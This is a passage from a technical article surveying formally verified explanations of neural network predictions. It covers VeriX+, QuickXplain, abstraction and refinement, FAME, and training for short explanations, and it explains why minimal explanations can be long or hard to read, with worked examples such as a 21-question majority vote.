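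Computing one explanation can require many of these queries. Testing each of VGG16's 150,528 input values separately would take up to 5.7 years at 20 minutes per query. Testing inputs in batches could greatly reduce this time if most of them were irrelevant, but batching helped much less on CNN-7, where the explanations contained more than half the pixels.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, add further difficulties. Their attention layers multiply together values that each depend on the input, and they use functions that don't split neatly into "on" and "off". The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer test, made the networks unusually small so that verifiers would have a chance of finishing. The networks have two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. Each query allows the brightness values to change by 1/255, a single step in an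 ordinary image file. The team made the test harder by leaving out queries that a simple method could already prove, but the networks are tiny by modern standards. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small language model that J-Miner explained with extracted rules, has more than ten thousand times as many parameters, and leading language models are far larger.

Small changes are also harder to define for text than for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a word can't change by 0.01. De Palma and colleagues expect that language data may require substantial changes to both verification and explanation methods. The safeNLP test avoids the definition problem by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. A separate network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks that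 this small network gives the right answer for every list in a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof covers only the small network, so the language model could still turn some other rewording into a list outside the box.

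## Why a proved minimal explanation can still be unreadable

If a verifier could answer every query instantly and correctly, no timeout would add features to an explanation, and every explanation would be minimal. People might still be unable to understand some of them. Marques-Silva acknowledges that in some domains, minimal sufficient explanations and contrastive explanations can be much larger than a human decision-maker can understand.

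### Majority and parity

A bank might ask 21 yes-or-no questions and approve anyone with at least 11 "yes" answers. A very small network can do this. It counts the "yes" answers, subtracts 10.5 and approves if the result is above 0.

Suppose an applicant answers "yes" to all 21 questions. Fixing any 11 of those answers guarantees approval, because the other ten can't outvote them. Fixing only ten isn't enough, because the other 11 could all be "no". Every minimal explanation therefore contains exactly 11 answers, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11 answers out of 21. These explanations are all the same length, so they are all minimum explanations too. A reader would understand the decision immediately if told that most of the answers were "yes".

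| "Yes" answers | Minimal sufficient explanations | Answers in each | Answers that must change to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 15 | 1,365 | 11 | 5 |
| 21 | 352,716 | 11 | 11 |

The narrowest approval has one explanation and the unanimous one has the most, but every explanation lists 11 answers. After a unanimous "yes", an applicant could change any ten answers and still get the loan, but an applicant who receives a single list of 11 might assume that changing any one of them would mean losing it.

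The problem is worse if the network computes parity, approving when the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any single answer reverses the decision, so the only minimal explanation contains all 21 answers, even though "the number of yes answers was odd" is again a complete explanation in one sentence. Each contrastive explanation contains just one answer, but there are 21 of them.

An explanation's length depends on its language as well as on the network. A sufficient explanation is a list of features and their values joined by "and", so it cannot express "most" or "odd". Ordinary if-then rules have a similar limit and need 252 conjunctions to describe a 5-of-10 unit.

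A richer language helps only when it suits what the network computes. There are 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵² yes-or-no functions of 21 yes-or-no answers, so a full description of most of them takes about two million binary digits in any notation. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) compute explanations that can relate features to each other, for example by requiring two inputs to add up to at least 1. These formulas can cover more inputs than a list of fixed values, but they describe the formulas as "large and complex" and rely on other tools to turn them into pictures.

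### Pixels and the perturbation radius

Unlike an answer on an application form, a single pixel's brightness has almost no meaning of its own, so nobody reads the 181 pixels of a typical VeriX digit explanation one by one. People look for a shape instead. Wu and colleagues observe that the pixels tend to be more scattered for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones, which process neighbouring pixels together. The highlighted image also doesn't show why a dark background pixel has to stay dark.

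The perturbation radius also affects the explanation's length. As Wu and colleagues reduced the radius for an image of a "0" from 100% of the brightness range to 10% and then 5%, more and more pixels dropped out of the explanation. At 1%, none were left.

The shortest explanation can't get shorter as the radius grows. A larger radius only adds inputs that the guarantee must cover, so a set of features that is sufficient at a large radius is also sufficient at any smaller one. (A single run of the deletion algorithm sometimes returns a shorter list at a larger radius, because it frees a different combination of features.) A user can therefore get a short explanation by choosing a small radius, but its guarantee will cover fewer inputs.

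### Many valid explanations for one decision

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) write in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* that one minimal explanation may not be enough, but the full set may be too large for anyone to understand. The majority example illustrates this dilemma.

Trained networks have the same problem. Wu and colleagues explained each of ten digit images using 100 random pixel orders and got explanations of many different sizes for the same prediction. De Palma and colleagues compared pixel orders on traffic signs, using a network with 20 ReLU units. With the same network, images and radius, VeriX's order gave explanations averaging 737 of the 1,024 pixels, while their own gave an average of 352.

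Wu and colleagues suggest using size as a rough guide to which explanation to trust. Shorter explanations are preferable because they usually leave more features free and so cover more inputs. But the 352,716 explanations of the unanimous vote are all the same size, so size can't be used to choose among them.

Another option is to summarise the whole set of minimal explanations, which would be more informative than any single list. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if at least one minimal explanation contains it, and necessary if all of them do. In the unanimous vote, all 21 answers are relevant and none is necessary. Under parity, all 21 are necessary.

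Biradar and colleagues combine the explanations into importance scores, using two measures from game theory and one measure of causal strength. In the unanimous vote, each answer appears in 11 out of every 21 explanations, so a scoring method that treats all features alike gives all 21 answers the same score. A reader learns that no answer mattered more than another, but not where the threshold lies, because a network that required 15 "yes" answers would also produce equal scores.

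A network's inner workings can likewise have many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks to compute logic gates and counted the circuits, or parts of a network, that could each account for that network's behaviour. The median count rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and every network had more than one.

### Guarantees about inputs that never occur

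An explanation can also be long because it has to rule out inputs that never occur.

Suppose the bank's 21 questions are really three questions, each in seven different wordings, and applicants always answer all seven wordings alike. Only 8 of the 2,097,152 possible combinations of answers then occur. A "yes" to two of the three underlying questions implies at least 14 "yes" answers, so a minimal explanation needs two answers instead of 11, and the number of minimal explanations falls from 352,716 to 147. A verifier without information about the wordings would still return 11 answers.

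Images have a similar problem because neighbouring pixels usually change together, whereas the verifier lets each free pixel vary separately. The counterexample that keeps a pixel in the explanation may be a pattern of speckles that no camera would produce. Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable radius can keep counterexamples realistic, but a radius limits only how much each pixel's value can change, not what pattern the changes form.

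Marques-Silva cites a proposal to infer input constraints from data and apply them when computing explanations. That would shorten the list in the 21-question example. But if the constraint comes from past applicants, the guarantee may fail for the first person who answers two wordings of the same question differently. Someone trying to deceive the network could also break the constraint on purpose, so the stricter guarantee, which doesn't rely on the constraint, is safer when attacks are a concern.

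### What user studies have measured

Studies of how much explanation people can use have mostly tested short lists of named items. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recommend at most 32 concepts per explanation. The largest share of their participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with a maximum of 8. Even the 11 answers in the majority example are too many if the limit is 8. Such limits don't carry over directly to pixels, because people can see hundreds of pixels as one shape.

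Two related papers study what makes rule-based explanations hard to use. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recruited 100 people for each of six experiments, and the two on explanation size had 88 and 73 participants after excluding those who failed practice questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that new concepts slowed people down the most, followed by the length of the explanation, while repeating the same variables made little difference. A shorter explanation could therefore take longer to use if it introduces a new concept.

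*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) tested length more directly, with 130 participants and explanations that justified a scheduling decision by citing people's preferences. Half the participants compared an explanation citing two preferences with one citing three, and the other half compared two with four. People tended to favour the shorter explanation, more strongly when the difference was larger, but no explanation cited more than four preferences.

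People don't always prefer simpler explanations, however. In *Explainable agency* (2024), participants generally rated a more complex explanation above a more abstract one on all five questions. About 56% indicated that keeping descriptions of the inference rules as footnotes helped their understanding and trust. But around 75% said that added background knowledge about heatwaves gave them no information, and participants called it obvious. The content of the additional text seems to have mattered more than its length.

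None of these studies gave people a verified explanation of a neural network's decision. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduce VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but leave the question of its usefulness to people for future work. Researchers in this area usually report the number of features in an explanation instead, which is easy to measure but only a stand-in for readability.

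The design of *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) could be adapted to verified explanations. The study randomly assigned people to see explanations in full, with details grouped together, with irrelevant details removed, or with both changes. Participants studied two examples with explanations and then faced six new cases without explanations. If a verified explanation had a small radius, the new cases would have to lie within it.

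### Do larger networks have longer explanations?

With a perfect verifier, a network's size can't directly affect its explanations. Whether an explanation is sufficient depends only on which prediction the network gives for each input, so two networks that always agree have the same sufficient explanations, even if one has a thousand times as many units. Size could still matter indirectly if larger networks tend to learn functions that need longer explanations. It also matters in practice because verifiers time out more often on large networks.

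Small networks can have long explanations. In the digit tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, where no network had more than 20 hidden units, the average explanation length ranged from 46.4% to 80.3% of the pixels. The pixels left out of an explanation could take any value, which helps explain the length.

De Palma and colleagues provide the most useful comparisons between sizes. The following figures are for their own pixel orders, with verifier-optimal explanations (which include features whose queries timed out) for the two convolutional networks:

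| Images | Smaller network | Larger network | Average pixels in explanation | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | FC-10x2 | FC-50x2 | 352 → 287 | Radius doubled |
| Digits | FC-10x2 | FC-50x2 | 71 → 83 | Radius doubled |
| Digits | CNN-3 | CNN-7 | 255 → 457 | More timeouts, and 3 images instead of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-3 | CNN-7 | 462 → 733 | Radius doubled, and 3 images instead of 10 |

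The traffic-sign result is evidence against a simple link between network size and explanation length. FC-50x2 has five times as many ReLU units as FC-10x2, and its larger radius should have made its explanations longer, but they were shorter. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the larger network is more robust. However, the result depends on the pixel order. With VeriX's order, the average explanation grew from 737 pixels for FC-10x2 to 852 for FC-50x2.

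The comparison between CNN-3 and CNN-7 on digits comes closest to isolating the effect of network size, because the radius, training method and verifier were the same. The average explanation grew by 202 pixels, but 155 of those were "unknown" pixels, so about three quarters of the increase may reflect the verifier's limits. The averages also come from different numbers of images.

Explanation length can also differ a lot between networks of the same size. Wu and colleagues ran the original VeriX method on two digit classifiers with 20 ReLU units each, using the same radius. The explanations averaged 187 pixels for the fully connected network and 106 for the convolutional one. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network had the longer explanations.

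The size of an explanation also depends on how the network was trained. Wu and colleagues retrained the fully connected digit network on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered to fool it. With VeriX+, the average explanation for a correct prediction fell from 177 to 128 pixels. These averages exclude images for which no change within the radius could alter the prediction, and retraining raised the share of such images from 4% to 52%. Counting them as explanations of zero pixels would make the averages about 170 and 61.

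Bassan and colleagues first compute an explanation on a simplified copy of the network, then restore the copy's units in stages. The explanation shrinks as the copy grows because the verifier's bounds on the original network become more accurate. The network being explained stays the same throughout, so this result does not show that larger networks have shorter explanations.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) varied image size and network depth separately. In one experiment, it kept the network at two hidden layers of 50 units while increasing the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. In another, it varied the number of layers. But it measured only running time, which for VeriX grew moderately with depth.

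There is good evidence that verified explanations take more time to compute on larger networks, and that the explanations computed in practice are often longer. But none of the experiments discussed here establishes that network size itself makes minimal explanations longer. To test that, researchers would have to train several networks of each size in the same way, explain the same images with the same radius and pixel order, and use only networks small enough for the verifier to settle every query.

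### What a long explanation can reveal

A long explanation may accurately describe a decision that rests on many weak cues. In the majority example, no ten answers guarantee approval, so a list of ten or fewer would mislead. A bank that reported only the three "main" answers would hide how its network works.

A long explanation can also be a sign that the network is wrong. For the ordinary digit network, Wu and colleagues found that VeriX+ explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. They trained a simple classifier to detect errors from the explanation's length and the network's confidence. On test sets drawn from equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, the classifier was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. Length alone was competitive with confidence, but computing confidence takes only one run of the network.

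Explanation length was more useful for spotting images of the wrong kind. Wu and colleagues gave a digit network traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, cropped and converted to greyscale. A randomly chosen traffic sign had a longer explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time, and a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph did 93% of the time. Length distinguished both kinds of image from digits better than the network's confidence did.

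A developer can use an explanation's length without reading the explanation, by setting a threshold and sending images with unusually long explanations to a person for review. That person still has to work out why the explanation is long, because many weak cues, a rule like parity, an unfamiliar image or a verifier that ran out of time could all produce the same pixel count.

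## Making verified explanations faster and smaller

The two main ways to speed up the deletion algorithm without weakening its guarantee are to send the verifier fewer queries and to make each query easier. VeriX+ mainly reduces the number of queries. Abstraction and refinement runs most queries on a smaller network, and FAME replaces most of them with a quick calculation that covers many features at once. A developer who can retrain the network can also try to train it so that its predictions have shorter explanations.

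### VeriX+: a better order and fewer queries

The original VeriX tests every pixel separately, so explaining one traffic sign image takes 1,024 queries. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how VeriX+ improves on this.

VeriX+ orders the pixels differently from VeriX, which ranks a pixel by setting it to zero or inverting it, usually a much bigger change than the perturbation radius allows. VeriX+ varies each pixel only within the radius, holds all the others fixed, and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries to free the pixels with the highest lower bounds first, because they are the least likely to matter.

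VeriX+ then works through the pixels by binary search. A single query tests whether half of them can vary together. If so, VeriX+ frees them all and tries to add the other half. If not, it splits the half in two and tries again with the smaller batches. Provided the verifier settles every query, this gives the same explanation as testing one pixel at a time in the same order. Two queries are enough if no pixel matters, but if every pixel matters, Wu and colleagues' formula gives 1,535 queries for 1,024 pixels, more than testing them separately would take. Batches therefore help most when the order puts long runs of irrelevant pixels together.

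Queries also take less time on average. To show that a ten-class network keeps its prediction, the verifier has to rule out nine rival classes. VeriX+ starts with the highest-scoring rival, because a counterexample is most likely there, and stops as soon as one check fails.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, is an alternative to the binary search. It also works with halves, but if it can't free the first half, it tries the whole of the second half before splitting either. This lets it change the order as it goes. Take the earlier three-input network with the score

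g = 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5

At the input (1, 1, 1), the deletion algorithm with the order x₃, x₁, x₂ gave the explanation {x₁, x₂}. QuickXplain starts from the same order but makes these queries:

| Query | Features free during the test | Lowest possible g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₃, x₁ | −0.5 | can't free both |
| 2 | x₂ | 0.5 | x₂ stays free |
| 3 | x₂, x₃ | −0.5 | can't add x₃ |
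| 4 | x₂, x₁ | 0.5 | x₁ stays free |
| 5 | x₂, x₁, x₃ | −0.5 | x₃ fixed |

The explanation is now {x₃}, the smallest possible, but finding it took five queries instead of three. QuickXplain doesn't always find a minimum explanation, and for 1,024 pixels it can need from 11 to 2,046 queries.

Wu and colleagues tested all of this on small networks, using the first 100 test images of each dataset and leaving out images for which no change within the radius could alter the prediction. The radius was 5% of the brightness range for MNIST and 1% for the others:

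| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ with binary search | VeriX+ with QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s | 179 pixels, 32 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s | 101 pixels, 47 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s | 333 pixels, 196 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s | 355 pixels, 330 s |
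| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s | 466 pixels, 317 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s | 553 pixels, 482 s |

The paper's headline figures, a 38% cut in explanation size on GTSRB and a 90% cut in time on MNIST, are the best results in the table, and both come from convolutional networks. On MNIST, the explanations shrank by only about 4% or 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest in the earlier version of the paper that VeriX's explanations of digits were already close to the smallest possible. Time fell least on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, by 45% with binary search and 28% with QuickXplain.

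Nearly all of the reduction in size came from the new pixel order. QuickXplain removed 63 pixels from the average explanation for the convolutional GTSRB network when it used VeriX's order, but less than one when it used the new order. With the new order, it also took 31% longer than binary search. Still, this version of QuickXplain averaged only 559 queries on that network, compared with 833 for an earlier adaptation using the same pixel order and 4,040 for a search method that repeatedly restarts from the beginning.

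VeriX+ can also explain some transformers. For a transformer that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway, it reduced the average explanation from 150 pixels to 91 and halved the time, to about six minutes. For one that classifies film reviews, the explanations averaged 15 tokens (words or parts of words) and took 37 seconds. But Wu and colleagues left out reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more, so the average may not apply to difficult reviews. The guarantee covers small changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens outside the explanation, and most of the lists it covers don't correspond to any word. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to large language models.

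The faster computation makes it more practical to use explanation length as a warning sign for wrong predictions and unfamiliar images. An MNIST explanation from the convolutional network now takes 42 seconds instead of more than seven minutes. Length may also help reveal tampering. The ordinary digit network's explanations averaged 466 pixels for images that had been altered to fool a network but that it still classified correctly, against 177 for unaltered images. But wrong predictions on unaltered images also tend to have long explanations, so length alone can't show whether an image was altered.

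### Abstraction and refinement

*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the paper by Bassan and colleagues that tested the sufficiency of Anchors, keeps the one-at-a-time search but runs most queries on a simplified copy of the network. To make the copy, the method merges units that behave similarly across the region being checked. It removes the merged units and replaces the constants in the next layer with ranges wide enough to cover anything those units could have contributed. The copy therefore gives a range of scores for each class, and the original network's score always lies within that range.

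The example that introduced interval bounds earlier comes from the same paper. Its network has three hidden units. With the second and third inputs held at 1, two of the units lie between 3 and 5, and the other lies between 6 and 7. A simple way to merge them is to give all three the range from 3 to 7, which is safe here because all the weights are positive. Class 1 adds the units with weights of 2, 1 and 1, so its score on the merged network lies between 4 × 3 = 12 and 4 × 7 = 28. The same calculation gives the other merged ranges:

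| Inputs held fixed | Network | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proof |
| second and third | all three units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proof |
| third only | all three units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no proof |
| third only | first two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proof |

The second row shows why a proof on the merged network also holds for the original. The original's scores lie inside the merged network's ranges, so if the lowest score for class 2 on the merged network is above the highest score for class 1, the same must be true of the original. The third row shows why an explanation that is minimal on the merged network need not be minimal on the original. With one unit split off again, fixing the third input is enough. On the fully merged network, the second input also seems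 necessary, but only because merging widened the ranges so much that they overlap when only the third input is fixed.

The algorithm starts with a copy that has 10% of the original's units and goes through the features in order:

1. Try to free the next feature, using the merged network. If the verifier finds a proof, leave the feature free and go on to the next one.
2. If it finds a counterexample instead, run the original network on that input. If the prediction changes, the counterexample is real, so fix the feature and go on.
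3. If the prediction stays the same, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it exists only because of the merging. Split some of the merged units, so that the copy grows by another 10% of the original's units, and try the same feature again.

If necessary, the algorithm enlarges the copy until it is the original network. For later features, it starts with a copy of the size that last worked, because queries get harder as more features become free. Given enough time, the algorithm produces the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm.

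Bassan and colleagues compared the two methods in full runs and under a time limit:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, original network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Full run, abstraction and refinement | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Reduction in time | 41% | 36% | 56% |
| Time limit in the second test | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels at the limit, original network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
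| Pixels at the limit, abstraction and refinement | 204 | 308 | 231 |

The explanations at the time limit vary widely in size from image to image (for GTSRB, the standard deviation is 234 pixels around an average of 231). They are also unfinished and still include every pixel that the algorithm has not yet freed, so 204 pixels against 409 means that the new method got further in 100 seconds, but doesn't mean that its final explanation is shorter.

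A user can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a sufficient explanation, since every set it reaches comes with a proof. Explanations were smaller when the copy could grow. The average MNIST explanation at the time limit then had 204 pixels, compared with 286 for the best fixed size that Bassan and colleagues report, 50% of the units. A copy fixed at 10% left 507 pixels because the ranges were too wide to prove much, and one fixed at 90% left 373 because each query was slow.

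The speedup is largest where queries are slow. On GTSRB, an average query took 1.9 seconds with a 10% copy and 15.7 seconds with a 90% copy. On the small safeNLP sentence classifier, which has few non-linear units to merge, total computation time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

### FAME: freeing many features at once

Even with smaller networks or larger batches, these methods must decide which features to try first. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method, *FAME* (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations), calculates how much freeing each feature could change the network's output, and frees as many features as it can in one step.

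Testing features separately is not enough, as a two-class network with four features shows. Suppose the predicted class is ahead by at least 5 points when all the features are fixed, and linear bounds of the kind CROWN produces show that freeing each feature could reduce this margin by at most the following amounts:

| Feature | Largest possible reduction | Running total if freed in this order | FAME's decision |
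|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | free |
| x₂ | 2 | 3 | free |
| x₃ | 3 | 6 | keep fixed |
| x₄ | 4 | 7 (without x₃) | keep fixed |

Any one of the four features can vary on its own, because no single reduction exceeds the margin of 5. But freeing all four could reduce the margin by 10, which might change the prediction. FAME adds up the reductions and frees features only while the total stays within the margin. It greedily takes the smallest reduction first, which here frees x₁ and x₂. No method could free three features here, since even the three smallest reductions add up to 6.

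With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin. Finding the largest set of features that can be freed without exceeding any margin is an NP-hard knapsack problem, like packing a bag with limits on both weight and volume. FAME's greedy method picks the feature whose worst effect, as a share of the available margin, is smallest. In an example from the paper, the margins over two rivals are 10 and 20. One feature could use up 2 and 8 points of them, a second 7 and 4, and a third 3 and 3. Their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%, so FAME frees the third feature, then the first. It can't also free the second, because the three together could use up 12 points of the first rival's margin of 10.

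In tests, the greedy method took roughly a tenth as long as an exact solver, and its explanations after one round were on average at most about nine pixels longer.

The calculation depends on how tight the linear bounds are, which get looser as more features vary. FAME therefore limits how many features may vary at once, calculates the bounds for that smaller region, and frees a batch no larger than the limit. It tries different limits and keeps the largest batch. Then it recalculates the bounds with those features free and looks for another batch. In the two-class example, if the largest reduction for x₃ fell from 3 to 1.5 after recalculation and the other figures stayed the same, FAME could free x₃ as well. When FAME can't find another batch to free, it tests the remaining features one by one with the same kind of bounds.

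The result is sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to these bounds, so it may still contain unnecessary features. A second phase can make it truly minimal. In this phase, FAME first searches for counterexamples that show a feature must stay fixed. It can do this for many features in parallel, because a counterexample remains valid however many other features are freed later. It then runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier on any features still in doubt.

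Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four of the networks that Wu and colleagues had trained:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 448 pixels, 0.4 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 190 pixels, 0.5 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
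| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 243 pixels, 1.0 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 379 pixels, 1.4 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME gave shorter explanations than VeriX+ on three of the four networks. On the convolutional GTSRB network, FAME's repeated rounds were 25 times as fast as VeriX+, and two more minutes of exact checking removed no further pixels. But on the fully connected MNIST network, the complete process saved almost no time.

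The fully connected GTSRB network is the exception, with FAME's explanations at 333 pixels against 313 for VeriX+. This doesn't contradict FAME's guarantee, because minimal explanations can differ in length. It is harder to understand why a single round gave only 243 pixels, since further rounds should free more pixels. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Someone using FAME on such a network could keep the result of every round and choose the shortest, since each one is sufficient.

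The two papers also report different results for VeriX+. On the fully connected MNIST network, Boumazouza and colleagues measured explanations of 280 pixels, while Wu and colleagues reported 180 with the same radius. FAME's 224 falls between them. On the convolutional MNIST network, FAME's explanations have 114 pixels, compared with 160 for VeriX+ in one paper and 101 in the other. Whether FAME produces shorter explanations of digits than VeriX+ therefore depends on which VeriX+ results are right for the images and settings used.

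FAME's main advantage is that it can produce an explanation when exact methods fail. Boumazouza and colleagues tested it on ResNet-2B, a network for CIFAR-10 photographs with connections that skip layers, where the exact version of VeriX+ consistently timed out or ran out of memory. One round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The remaining explanation has 548 pixels, more than half the image, and nobody knows how many of them are necessary. Boumazouza and colleagues also report a lower figure of 241 freed pixels for the complete process, which includes a final round of single-pixel tests, and they don't reconcile the two figures. ResNet-2B is also far smaller than the largest network that FaVeX has explained.

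### Training networks to have short explanations

All these methods start from a trained network and look for a short explanation of its prediction. A short explanation may not exist, and if one does, finding it can be very hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding the shortest explanation remains Σ₂ᴾ-hard even if the result is allowed to be longer than the minimum by a factor of almost the square root of the number of features.

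Their alternative is to train a network that outputs an explanation along with each prediction. They call this sufficient subset training. The network has a second set of outputs, one for each input feature, with values between 0 and 1. Features whose values reach a threshold form the explanation. During training, the network processes each example twice. In the second pass, the chosen features keep their values while the others change. Training minimises

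L = L_pred + λ × L_faith + ξ × L_card

L_pred is the ordinary prediction error. L_faith is large if the second pass gives a different prediction from the first. L_card is the sum of the values in the explanation output, so minimizing it favors short explanations. The developer sets λ and ξ. Without L_card, the network could choose every feature, which is always sufficient. If L_card has too much weight, the sets become too small and accuracy may fall.

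The meaning of "sufficient" depends on how the other features change in the second pass. They can be set to a fixed value such as black, to random values, or to values from an attack that searches within the perturbation radius for a change of prediction. Only the attack matches the definition behind verified explanations. Training with it still doesn't prove that an explanation is sufficient, because the attack tries only some of the inputs within the radius and may miss a counterexample.

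A verifier could supply the missing proof. The network has already proposed a set of pixels, so checking that the set is sufficient takes one query, while the deletion algorithm needs 784 for a digit. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the check would take at most a minute instead of up to 13 hours. It would not show whether the set is minimal. The check would also require a network that a verifier can handle, and the paper's examples include ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than the images in the verified tests above.

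Bassan, Eliav and Gur report that their networks predict about as accurately as ordinary ones and produce concise explanations quickly. Training on partly altered inputs also makes the network less likely to give strange outputs for the unnatural images that such tests create.

Another option is to leave the network's outputs as they are and train it to resist small changes to its input. Wu and colleagues did this with their fully connected digit network and shortened its average explanation from 177 to 128 pixels. After each round of training, they altered half the training images to fool the network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.8% to 92.9%, while accuracy on altered images rose from 23.7% to 82.7%.

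That is a small drawback for explanations more than a quarter shorter, at least on handwritten digits. VeriX+ still proves that each explanation is sufficient for the retrained network. But training alone doesn't make verified explanations scale. De Palma and colleagues used networks trained specifically to be verifiable, and FaVeX still needed around an hour or more per image on the one with 17 million parameters.

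### Which results can be compared

The table lists average results from the papers above. VeriX+ appears twice for some networks because two teams ran it.

| Method and who ran it | Images and network | Radius | Hardware | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+, Wu and colleagues | MNIST, two layers of 10 units | 0.05 | AMD Ryzen 7 workstation | 180 | 28 s |
| VeriX+, Boumazouza and colleagues | the same network | 0.05 | Apple M2 Pro | 280 | 14 s |
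| FAME, then VeriX+ | the same network | 0.05 | Apple M2 Pro | 224 | 14 s |
| Abstraction and refinement | MNIST, seven layers of 200 units | 0.01 | not given | 204 | stopped at 100 s |
| VeriX+, Wu and colleagues | GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.01 | AMD Ryzen 7 workstation | 356 | 251 s |
| VeriX+, Boumazouza and colleagues | the same network | 0.01 | Apple M2 Pro | 338 | 185 s |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | the same network | 0.01 | Apple M2 Pro | 322 | 138 s |
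| Abstraction and refinement | GTSRB, larger convolutional | 0.01 | not given | 231 | stopped at 10,000 s |
| FAME, repeated rounds | CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | 2/255 | Nvidia A100 | 548 | 32 minutes |

The safest comparisons are between FAME and the VeriX+ runs by Boumazouza and colleagues, because both used the same network, radius and computer. The two sets of VeriX+ results also share a network and radius, but their explanations of digits differ by 100 pixels, so the difference in time can't be attributed to the hardware.

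The abstraction rows shouldn't be ranked with the others. On MNIST, their network is much larger, and their radius is a fifth of the one used for VeriX+ and FAME. In a separate test of abstraction and refinement on MNIST, raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels. The GTSRB rows share a radius, but one network distinguishes 43 kinds of sign and the other 10. Also, when a search stops at its time limit, we can't tell from the result how long the finished explanation would be.

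Comparing times across papers is just as risky. Bassan and colleagues explained a taxiway network in 36 seconds and compared this with the 8,815 seconds in the original VeriX paper. They used the same network design but a different verifier, and their explanations averaged 699 pixels, nearly half the image. The VeriX paper gave no explanation size for that network, so the faster method may have produced longer explanations.

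## Changing the guarantee or the vocabulary to get a readable explanation

For the applicant who answered "yes" to all 21 of the bank's questions, every minimal explanation of the approval contains 11 answers, so a faster verifier can't find a shorter one. To give a shorter or clearer reason, the bank has to change what the explanation guarantees or stop explaining decisions in terms of single features.

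### Accepting a high probability

A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that preserves the prediction with a probability of at least δ when the other features vary at random. A set S qualifies if

P(f(x) = f(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ

Here v is the input being explained, and x is a random input from some assumed distribution. If δ is 1 and every input has some chance of occurring, S is an ordinary sufficient explanation.

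Suppose the bank holds seven of the applicant's "yes" answers fixed and flips a fair coin for each of the other 14 answers. Approval requires at least four more "yes" answers. Only 470 (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) of the 16,384 possible outcomes have three or fewer, so the probability of approval is 97.1%.

| "Yes" answers held fixed | Further "yes" answers needed | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
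| 0 | 11 of 21 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 of 18 | 76.0% |
| 6 | 5 of 15 | 94.1% |
| 7 | 4 of 14 | 97.1% |
| 10 | 1 of 11 | 99.95% |
| 11 | none | 100% |

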